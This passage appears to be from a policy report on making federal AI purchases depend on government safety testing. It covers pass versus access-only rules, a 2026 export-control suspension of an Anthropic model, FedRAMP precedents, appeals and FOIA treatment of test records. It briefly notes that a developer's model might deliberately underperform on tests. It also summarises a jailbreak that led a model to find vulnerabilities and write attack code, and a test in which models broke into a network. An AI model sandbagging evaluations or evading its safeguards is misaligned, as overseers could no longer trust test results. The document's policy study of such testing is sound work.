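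Access-only rules also preserve cooperation. A developer that loses nothing from a bad result has reason to supply its best agent software and to point out weaknesses that the testers overlooked. Under a pass rule, it would benefit if its model deliberately underperformed, which testers struggle to detect. That could make the test less accurate, so the 80 percent in the example might hold under an access-only rule but fall under a pass rule.

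The obvious objection is that Tamarack could receive a report that its model breaks into networks, change nothing, and sell the model to the Department of Labor the next month with a valid certificate.

### The case for a pass

In his Third Way memo, Sexton argued that a model that fails its review should not reach the public, as with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He wanted decisions to be time-bound and reversible where possible. He said he was not proposing a new government veto over releases, because he believed the White House already had one and used it without rules.

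The arithmetic gives him some support. Suppose a failed test delays a model by a month and costs its developer $200 million, the estimate for a company of Anthropic's size in May 2026. Wrongly failing 1.8 safe models then costs $360 million a year. A pass rule that kept 1.6 dangerous models off the market would repay that cost if each would otherwise have done $225 million of harm on average, the equivalent of a 22.5 percent chance of causing a $1 billion incident or a 2.25 percent chance of causing a $10 billion one. The calculation assumes that developers hold back a failed model altogether, which a contract condition cannot ensure.

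A pass rule needs a defensible threshold. Officials could set an absolute one, such as failing any model that can complete a given attack on a simulated network, but most frontier models might exceed it within a year or two, leaving the government with few, if any, developers to buy from. They could instead measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already get, but then one dangerous release would make it easier for every later model to pass. A workable rule might use the comparison for ordinary cases and keep an absolute limit for the most serious, such as substantial help in making a pathogen.

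**A pass could look like an endorsement.** In the example, CAISI passes at least one dangerous model in 36 percent of years (1 − 0.8²), and agencies and private customers would have relied on those passes. Sexton acknowledged that a finding of safety is an assessment, not a scientific fact, but an advertisement is unlikely to include that caution. The certificate could limit the damage by naming the model version, the tests and the time allowed, and by stating what the testers tried and failed to get the model to do under those conditions.

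A pass rule also gives officials a way to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. Publishing the criteria, giving comparable models identical tests, and requiring a technical official to sign a written decision make this harder. The FRONTIER Act is weak on the last point because it would require the commerce secretary to consult the under secretary for AI security before restricting a model, but not to get that official's agreement.

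### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the government stopped access to a frontier model without having published criteria for doing so. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

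On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the license requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

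Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company concluded that the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's concerns, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026).

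Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the finding, and the government never published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

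CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but both could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap and officials may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic's statement also shows how readily a developer will cite a tester's opinion in its own announcement, even without a formal pass.

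The government had tested Fable before the launch too. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Sexton wrote that the Amazon warning went to officials who had not taken part in those evaluations. To prevent that, a pass rule should send any new complaint about a model that CAISI has passed to CAISI first, and officials should reopen the decision only on evidence that the testers had not considered.

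The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that his letter also mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards" but did not elaborate.

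On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests than before.

In effect, the government applied a repair rule in reverse, imposing the penalty first, then discussing the problem, then accepting a repair. It published no explanation of why the original safeguards were inadequate or why the new filter was enough. If it had started with a written finding and given Anthropic a week to reply, Anthropic could have submitted its comparison with other models while customers kept their access. That would have been better if the risk was as small as Anthropic claimed. But if the jailbreak had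 exposed Mythos's full hacking ability, even a week's delay might have been too long, so a repair rule needs an emergency exception.

Mayer Brown also doubted the directive's legal basis. The Commerce Department had treated remote access to a model as an export, contrary to three of its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give it that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to block the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle whether the directive was legal.

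Anthropic objected that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing. It has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All four sell AI, so the government should not adopt their cutoffs without examining them, but CAISI could use the criteria and set its own cutoffs.

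### What members of Congress asked

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before acting. They also asked who would decide on restoring access, and by what criteria.

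On August 3, Democratic Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent a broader letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but complained that opaque and unpredictable decisions would lead customers to plan around American models and turn to Chinese ones. They cited a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the June directive, which shows what investors expected but not that any customer switched. They also raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company had released to a limited group on June 26 after talks with the administration. The OpenAI case weakens Sexton's suggestion that officials may have been singling out Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order.

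The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions. One asked how it would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks, remediable vulnerabilities, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk". Those categories fit the rules in the table well. An isolated jailbreak calls for a reply, a remediable vulnerability calls for a repair, and only an unacceptable capability justifies a refusal. The senators also asked about notice, technical evidence, decision deadlines, emergency standards and appeals. They did not mention federal contracts, but an agency drafting a pass-fail condition would need to answer each of these questions.

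The senators also asked how the administration records changes that officials request informally when an export control or other penalty may follow. A repair rule would lead to many such requests, so the clause should require CAISI to put each one in writing.

### Losing a contract and losing the right to release

A developer that fails a test required for federal contracts can still sell the same model to other customers, such as hospitals, whereas the June directive took Fable 5 away from every customer. The name of ARI's proposed "greenlight for release" blurs this difference because it suggests permission to release a model, while the penalty is the loss of federal contracts.

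Since the contract penalty is milder, wrongly failing a model does less damage, and the government can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Correctly failing a model also achieves less, because an agency that refuses a dangerous model is still exposed to attackers who use it. If nine in ten developers released a failed model anyway, the pass rule in the example would keep only 0.16 dangerous models a year off the market. The penalty works better for defects that harm the buyer, such as being easy for outsiders to hijack, because the agency avoids the risk by not buying the model.

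Anthropic wants any power to block releases to rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Until Congress passes one, officials could still use export controls to restrict a model tested under a contract. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. CAISI is in the same department as his bureau, so a finding it made under an access-only condition could prompt another is-informed letter. A developer would weigh that risk before handing over a reduced-safeguard model. The clause could promise the developer a copy of the finding and a chance to reply before officials used it to restrict a release, except in an emergency.

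### When the government misses its deadline

The length of the review was contested from the start. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed order with a rejected draft from May that allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The rule also has to specify what happens when the review period ends, whatever its length.

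Suppose CAISI fails to finish five of the 20 tests on time. If models with unfinished tests count as cleared, as under the sample clause and the American AI Security Act, an average of 0.5 dangerous models are cleared without a finished test. Testing would have caught 0.4 of them, so the number of dangerous models cleared doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If the models have to wait instead, an average of 4.5 safe ones are held up, and CAISI could keep a company out of the federal market by not finishing its test, leaving the company no decision to appeal.

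Provisional eligibility is a good compromise for contracts. If testing ran late, agencies could buy the model while CAISI finished, knowing they might have to stop using it. GSA's clause already lets the government suspend a model at any time. The same approach would not work for a rule about release when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. A longer wait is easier to justify in that case.

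The clock should start when CAISI confirms that the model works, and pause while the testers are waiting for something from the company. If it started on the day of submission, a company could supply a faulty connection and let the time run out. A single extension, with written reasons, would cover difficult cases.

Some delays are likely even with adequate staff. Twenty 30-day tests a year would put an average of 1.6 models under test at any time. If submissions arrived at random, three or more tests would overlap about 23 percent of the time. Such overlaps would be more common if competitors launched in the same weeks.

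### Appeals

Existing procurement remedies are too slow for a developer contesting a failed test. The Government Accountability Office has up to 100 days to decide a protest, and by then the developer may be preparing its next model. A pass-fail condition therefore needs its own appeal process, lasting perhaps ten days, with protests and the courts available afterward.

The simplest appeal would be a second test by another team, but this favors developers because it could clear dangerous models as well as safe ones. If the second team made mistakes at the same rates as the first and independently of it, it would clear 1.62 of the 1.8 safe models wrongly flagged each year. It would also clear 0.32 of the 1.6 dangerous models flagged, raising the number missed from 0.4 to 0.72. It would be better for a reviewer to start with the first team's records and check whether the model did what the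 report describes. The federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as assessors under the executive order could do this.

The FRONTIER Act has a useful model for the notice that begins an appeal. Each emergency order from the commerce secretary would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk, the criteria for lifting the order and any repair that would help. An order could also apply only to certain users or uses. A similar notice of failure might state that Tamarack cannot supply agencies with a version of its model that has unrestricted programming tools, and that CAISI will clear that version once a filter stops a listed set of attacks. The Department of Labor, which wants the model only to summarize claims, could then buy a version without those tools during the appeal.

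## FedRAMP as a precedent and a vehicle

FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, has run a standard review of those services since 2011. The cloud company that sells Tamarack's model would need a FedRAMP authorization to serve the Department of Labor even without a testing condition. Drafters could model a review of AI models on FedRAMP, or they could add a model test to the existing cloud review.

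### From application to authorization

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, created FedRAMP in a memorandum dated December 8, 2011, according to Young's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024). Agencies had cited security as a reason to avoid cloud computing. *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), a report by the think tank ITIF, says the program covered every agency cloud deployment except those run inside a federal facility for a single organization.

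Under the traditional rules, a cloud company first chooses a security level (low, moderate or high) according to how much harm a breach would do. Each level has a baseline, a list of controls from NIST's catalog, such as encryption, limits on who can log in and records of what users did. The company documents how it meets each control, then hires an accredited private firm, called a third-party assessment organization, to check the controls.

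The company also needs an agency to sponsor it. An official at the Department of Labor, for example, would read the assessor's report and, if the remaining risk seemed acceptable, sign an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff would then review the documents and list the service in a public marketplace.

If the Department of Agriculture later wanted the same service, it would reuse the package, though its own official would still sign an authorization. Under the law Congress passed in December 2022 to codify FedRAMP, the assessment in the package "shall be presumed adequate" for that authorization (U.S. Code, 2023). An agency may still add its own security requirements where necessary (Inside Government Contracts, *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program*, 2023). After authorization, the company keeps scanning for weaknesses and reports incidents, unfixed problems and significant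 changes to the service.

### The 20x reform

By late 2024 the process had nearly stopped working. FedRAMP (2025) described "a program operating in crisis", in which a newcomer that found a sponsor could expect to wait two to three years. In March 2025 GSA, which runs the program, announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x. Companies using the new path replace long written descriptions of their controls with Key Security Indicators, which are measurable results that software can check.

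The 2024 figure in the table comes from Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), and the 2025 total from FedRAMP's *Timeline*. The latest count of services is on FedRAMP's home page.

| Measure | Before the reform | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizations in a year | 49 in fiscal 2024 | 144 in fiscal 2025 |
| Final authorization time | More than a year, at times almost two | Under 30 days for FedRAMP's final review |
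| Services waiting | Nearly 90 | Backlog cleared by September 2025 |
| Services authorized in total | A little more than 350 in 13 years | 557 by late 2026, 37 of them under 20x |

The new path explains little of the 2025 increase, since 131 of the 144 authorizations went through under the traditional rules. FedRAMP moved almost its entire staff onto the backlog and made the final review less demanding. Reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, but now they checked that agencies had the information to judge the risk themselves. A CAISI with a backlog might do the same, giving agencies its findings and leaving them to decide whether a model is acceptable.

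FedRAMP has published much more about how long authorization takes than about what it costs. In January 2026 it asked for comments on a plan for reporting assessment costs. An industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, complained in 2024 that the expense kept several agencies from sponsoring any service.

FedRAMP issued consolidated rules on June 24, 2026, and its *Propelling Change* (2026) declared 20x open to all cloud providers. In May, FedRAMP had renamed authorizations "certifications" and replaced the security levels with classes (FedRAMP, 2026). Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to low, moderate and high, and Class A is a new entry level.

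### The fast lane for AI

In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. The service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and control over each user's access
- keep anything the model learned from an agency's data inside that agency's environment, unless the agency agreed otherwise
- show demand from at least five of the large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, or have a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers
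- be on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI planned to get the low-level authorization by early November 2025, and announced the moderate-level authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification under the new rules in the fall of 2026. According to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, in early November ChatGPT held a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B certification, and some Anthropic products had begun the process. These examples cover only the 20x path, and agencies can also use a developer's models through a larger cloud platform with its own certification.

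The criteria cover login systems, data handling and demand, and FedRAMP does not have to assess whether the model could help a user attack a network.

### What the cloud market shows about buying conditions

Nearly 500 companies have invested significantly in meeting FedRAMP's traditional rules, although a cloud company that wants no federal customers can ignore them. A buying condition can thus create an industry standard without a licensing law, but this one often applied only to products sold to the government. FedRAMP found that its requirements had pushed companies to build separate government versions that cost more than their commercial products and were not as good. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was one of these versions.

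A testing condition that covered only what agencies buy could have the same effect on AI. Tamarack could submit a limited government edition to CAISI and sell the banks a stronger model that the government had not tested. The sample clause prevents this because it applies to every new frontier model the developer releases.

FedRAMP also relies on private assessors, so the government doesn't have to hire enough staff to inspect every data center. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) identified a weakness in this arrangement: the assessors work for the companies they assess. The government's own review can fail too. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP authorized one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products even though federal reviewers had complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security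 documentation."

Any pass-fail rule for models would meet similar pressure, because refusing a supplier that agencies depend on harms the agencies as well as the supplier. Using assessors that the developer does not pay, such as the research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would remove the conflict of interest but not this pressure.

Long waits for FedRAMP review hurt small companies most. Before the reform, a start-up needed a sponsor to enter the market, and a few overburdened agency security teams held up reviews for everyone. The AI fast lane also puts young companies at a disadvantage, since they will struggle to show demand from five large agencies that cannot yet use their products. FedRAMP has reduced the problem by opening a path that needs no sponsor. A testing condition should not require one either, so that a developer can submit a model to CAISI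 before any agency has shown interest in it.

Even the improved program depends on having enough staff. At the start of fiscal 2026, FedRAMP had nearly ten unfilled full-time jobs and called hiring and keeping qualified people its biggest risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

FedRAMP's assessors check a service against a list of known controls. They can establish whether the company encrypts data or limits administrators' access, and two competent assessors should usually reach the same answer. CAISI's testers try to discover what a model can do, and they have no complete list of things to look for. A cloud service can also have excellent security and still run a model that writes attack code for anyone who asks.

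In response to OpenAI's July 2026 test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told cloud companies that could not fix known weaknesses quickly to stay out of the marketplace, according to MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*. This made sense for a program that protects agencies from attackers, but it concerned the potential victims of such models and not the models themselves.

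On August 4, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could now use GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, a service FedRAMP had already authorized. In April, the same service had been running GPT-5.5. OpenAI had relaxed some safety restrictions only for the July test, so agencies did not get that version of the model. But the FedRAMP certificate would have covered the new models whatever their abilities.

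Frequent changes caused trouble for FedRAMP even before chatbots. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated in 2023 that approval of a significant change took 4 to 12 months, during which an AI developer might replace its model twice. In a 2024 memorandum, OMB told FedRAMP to let companies deploy changes "without requiring advance approval" for each one. Companies may now notify agencies of a change instead of asking permission, and OpenAI uses this procedure to add features. From January 2027, an independent assessor must also examine every Key Security Indicator once a year, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026).

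FedRAMP therefore handled fast-changing products by giving up advance review, which is the main thing a testing condition would add. Its approach suits ordinary software, where most updates fix or extend something assessors already understand, but a new AI model can have a dangerous ability that the old one lacked.

### Cryptographic modules

NIST already runs a pass-fail test that affects what agencies can use. Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Under federal standards, an agency that uses encryption to protect its information should use a validated module. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) explains that accredited laboratories test the modules, NIST checks the laboratories' reports and validates modules that meet every requirement,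 and FedRAMP enforces the rule for cloud services.

This is closer to a testing condition than the rest of FedRAMP is, because NIST itself decides whether a product passes. It is also an easier test than any CAISI runs, because a laboratory can give the encryption module a known key and message and compare the output with the correct result.

The queue is nonetheless long. NIST has been replacing the FIPS 140-2 standard with FIPS 140-3. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules under NIST review and another 234 in laboratory testing, against 614 full FIPS 140-3 certifications. All FIPS 140-2 certificates were to become "historical" on September 21, 2026, whether or not their replacements were ready.

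FedRAMP gave cloud companies caught by the deadline three choices. They could switch to a module that already had the new validation, keep their old one, or adopt a new one still awaiting approval. Companies that chose either of the last two had to record the choice as an open security risk, and many sellers ended up doing this instead of meeting the mandatory testing requirement. FedRAMP declined to advise companies further and blamed the backlog on NIST.

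Patches create a worse dilemma. SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic modules, estimated in *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* that a code change to fix a critical flaw could start a recertification lasting another two years. SafeLogic profits from customers who want to avoid that wait, so its figure may be high. But the problem is real enough that FedRAMP adopted a policy of generally preferring the patched version when a company cannot have software that is both validated and free of known flaws.

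A testing condition for models needs a similar exception. If Tamarack found that a simple trick defeated its safeguards, it should be able to install a better filter the same day and tell CAISI afterward. The exception should cover only changes that restrict what the model does. Otherwise Tamarack could release a more capable model without prior testing by calling it a patch.

### Attaching a model test to certification

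FedRAMP's encryption rule, *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), shows how a CAISI record could enter the package. It requires most providers to list the modules that protect federal customer data and state whether NIST has validated them. Using validated modules is optional in Classes A and B, recommended in Class C and required in Class D. FedRAMP asks for the result of NIST's tests rather than repeating them.

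A parallel rule might require each provider to name every frontier model in its service, with the version and the date CAISI received it. The cloud company in the Tamarack example would add the new model's certificate to its package before moving the Department of Labor to the model on March 1. The Department of Agriculture would see the same certificate and not have to ask for its own. But a rule that copied the encryption ladder exactly would do little, because the chatbots with 20x certifications are in Classes B and C. To have much effect, the rule would have to make certificates compulsory from Class B upward.

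Several bodies would have to act:

| Body | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Publish a guideline on what a model test record contains and what it proves |
| FedRAMP Board, a panel of agency officials | Add the record to the requirements for certification |
| FedRAMP's staff at GSA | Write the requirement into the consolidated rules, normally after public comment |
| OMB | Amend its 2024 memorandum if a provider had to wait for a certificate before changing models |

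Under the U.S. Code, the FedRAMP Board sets and updates the requirements for authorizations, "consistent with standards and guidelines" from NIST. It could therefore require a test without a new law, as long as the test counted as part of a security assessment. As with an agency's own purchasing rules, hijacking tests would clearly qualify, pathogen tests probably would not, and tests of cyber capability would fall in between. The Board would have a stronger legal basis than a president relying on general purchasing law, but only for the part of CAISI's work that protects the buyer.

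FedRAMP has experience using other organizations' assessments. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a plan for a temporary, faster route to FedRAMP's lowest level for services that had passed an outside review, such as the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors.

A single agency would find it harder to add a model test on its own. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a public preview of the new rules, requires an agency that wants more than the standard package to have a demonstrable need and notify FedRAMP. The rule is meant to stop 20 departments from asking the same company for 20 different documents. That is also a good reason to put the certificate in the standard package if agencies want it.

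The presumption of adequacy would then create a risk. Because it applies to everything in the package's security assessment, officials could more easily mistake a certificate of submission for a safety approval, so the certificate should state that it contains no finding. If the Board wanted agencies to weigh CAISI's results, it would have to include those results in the package, and every agency that uses the service could then ask to read them.

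**Timing.** Certification rules take effect when a company adds a model to a government service, which may happen long after the public release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first limited group of customers on June 26, more than five weeks before Kelley reported that agencies had it. A FedRAMP rule could require proof that CAISI had received the model 30 days before any outside customer did, but a reviewer would notice a late submission only after the release. The rule would still deter a developer that expected to seek federal customers. FedRAMP could give a model submitted late the "in remediation" label it added to its marketplace in July 2026, and remove the label once CAISI finished its tests.

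FedRAMP would also miss some federal uses of AI. It covers cloud services that process unclassified information, so it would not reach classified systems or a copy of Llama that an agency runs on its own premises. The FedRAMP provisions also expire five years after the 2022 act that created them, so Congress would have to renew them by December 2027. A contract clause would avoid both limits and bind the seller directly. FedRAMP is more useful as a way for agencies to check that a seller has complied.

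### The GSA and CAISI partnership

GSA and CAISI already work together on evaluating AI for agencies under a memorandum of understanding announced on March 18, 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that CAISI will help develop ways to measure performance, security and functionality in GSA's USAi platform. GSA and CAISI also plan guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring systems once agencies are using them. GSA said CAISI would also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, and that other agencies would get checklists for their own evaluations.

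"Pre-deployment" means something different here than in CAISI's agreements with developers. GSA wants to test a product before an agency starts using it, even if the public has had it for months. The partnership does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and neither announcement makes a good result a condition of sale.

The partnership could still lead to a testing condition, because GSA chooses which models USAi offers. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using the platform in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. GSA could require a CAISI certificate before adding a new frontier model to USAi, and it would not need the FedRAMP Board's approval to do so. A developer that refused would lose convenience and some usage, but it would remain eligible to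 sell to those agencies through its own contract or a reseller.

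## Trade secrets and public-records requests under existing law

If CAISI shared its findings on Tamarack's model with the Department of Labor, both agencies would hold a copy, and anyone could ask either of them for it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. An agency that withholds part of a document must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

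Tamarack supplies some of the test records, such as its safety report, its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) and perhaps the weights. CAISI writes others, including the test questions, scores and test report. The purchase produces proposals and contracts. FOIA covers only records an agency has, so if CAISI tests the model on Tamarack's servers, nobody can get the weights from CAISI through a FOIA request.

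### The developer's own documents

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the government obtained from a "person", which includes companies but not federal agencies. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the D.C. Circuit defines a trade secret narrowly, as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device with a direct link to production. Tamarack's training recipe would fit, and its weights very probably would too. Its safety report might not, because the same court refused trade secret status to facts about how an airbag performs, as opposed to how it is made. Tamarack would then have to show that the report is confidential commercial information.

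*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store redeemed through the food-stamp program. Under a 1974 test, an agency could usually withhold information it had required companies to submit only if it showed that release would cause them substantial competitive harm. The trial judge found the department's evidence speculative and ordered release. The department did not plan to appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case and won in the Supreme Court. A developer could likewise have to protect its own secrets in court if CAISI stopped defending a case.

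The justices gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. They held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is required. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider assurances anyway, and accepts implied ones, such as a long history of protecting similar records. Trial judges in Washington have treated a missing assurance as one factor among several, while other judges have assumed that the exemption requires an assurance.

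An agency can also remove the protection by telling companies in advance that it will publish what they submit. Drafters of a testing condition could therefore settle much of this in the clause, for example by stating that CAISI will publish an overall cyber score but keep Tamarack's documents private. Executive Order 14409 makes access to covered frontier models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which would probably count as an assurance of confidentiality for the cyber program.

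General promises of openness do not make a company's confidential documents public. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a passengers' group asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the documents behind its decision to let the plane fly again. The agency found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. The agency's head had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), Judge David Tatel held for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel that neither had explicitly promised to release these documents. The case resembles a pass-fail testing condition because the government was deciding whether a product was safe enough to return to service. The company's material stayed secret despite the obvious public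 interest.

A developer's own publishing habits may weaken its claim more. Frontier developers often release a system card with a new model, reporting its abilities and safety tests. A company that always publishes its cyber scores there cannot easily argue that it customarily keeps such scores private, though it can argue this for details it leaves out. It will also need evidence to support its claim. According to the Department of Justice, courts look at whether a company restricts access to the records, marks them as confidential and requires confidentiality agreements, and a judge in one case rejected companies' unsworn objections.

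### Whether compulsion still matters

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit considered safety reports that a nuclear industry institute had voluntarily given the regulator. The court protected voluntarily submitted information if the provider did not customarily release it to the public, and kept the harder-to-meet competitive-harm test for information the government required. Under that ruling, documents submitted under CAISI's present agreements would have been judged by the easier test for voluntary information. A testing condition would probably have moved the same documents to the competitive-harm test, because companies would have had to hand them over to keep their federal sales.

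*Argus Leader* removed most of that difference. The justices saw no persuasive reason to give the same word two such different meanings, and a trial judge in Washington has since applied the customary-privacy test to both kinds of submission.

Compulsion still affects whether the government promises privacy. The same judge suggested that the government often makes no such promise when it requires a submission. If a court decided that Exemption 4 requires an assurance of privacy, a testing condition without one could expose Tamarack's documents to disclosure. Adding a sentence to the clause that gives this assurance would fix the problem.

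Making testing a contract condition would also affect how an agency justifies withholding records. Since 2016 an agency has had to foresee that a release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges in Washington have accepted the argument that a release would hurt the submitter's business and so discourage others from sharing similar information. CAISI can make that argument easily while testing is voluntary. It would be harder to make under a contract condition because developers would have less choice, although one that earns under 1 percent of its revenue from the government might still stop selling to it. In New York, the Second Circuit looks only for harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, and a federal judge in San Francisco considered the loss of privacy alone enough.

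### The government's own findings

A score that CAISI produces fits Exemption 4 less easily, because CAISI did not obtain it from anyone. In the closest precedent, *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969), a New York judge found that the agency's hearing aid test results were not "obtained from a person". The agency had received only the hearing aids from outside, and its own staff had tested them with government equipment. CAISI likewise receives a model and tests it with its own benchmarks.

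One trial judge's ruling from 1969 does not bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in 2004, holding that government inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins came from the company. Tatel took a middle position on the FAA's comments about Boeing's submissions: the exemption covers an agency's own analysis only if releasing it would reveal the company's information. On that reasoning, CAISI could withhold a sentence explaining that Tamarack's filter reads only the first part of a long request. It would have more trouble withholding the bare fact that the model broke into 9 of 20 test networks.

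The finding would also have to be commercial in itself. The Department of Justice notes a 2013 ruling that harm to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. Performance data on a product that competitors have not seen is more likely to qualify, though less so once the product is on sale and anyone can test it.

CAISI may be unable to withhold its unpublished test questions. Agencies used to rely on Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules and practices, to withhold material that would help people evade the rules. The Supreme Court ended that in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), and no other exemption clearly covers an unclassified question written by CAISI's staff. CAISI could reduce the risk by using a private organization's questions, since Exemption 4 can cover confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government.

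Pass criteria would be even harder to keep secret. The passengers' group argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become "secret law", meaning rules an agency applies without publishing them. The court disagreed because the methods were Boeing's own and bound nobody else. A threshold that CAISI applied to every developer would look much more like law.

### Classified and internal records

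Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, the information must belong to the government or be under its control, and an official must be able to describe the damage that release could cause. The order's list of subjects officials may classify includes weapons of mass destruction and vulnerabilities in systems important to national security, so it would cover the classified cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, and probably a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen. The order also forbids classification to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so Tamarack could not ask CAISI to classify a poor result for commercial reasons.

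Classification also limits who can use a finding. A Department of Labor contracting officer without a clearance could not read it, and neither could most of the Tamarack engineers who would have to fix the problem.

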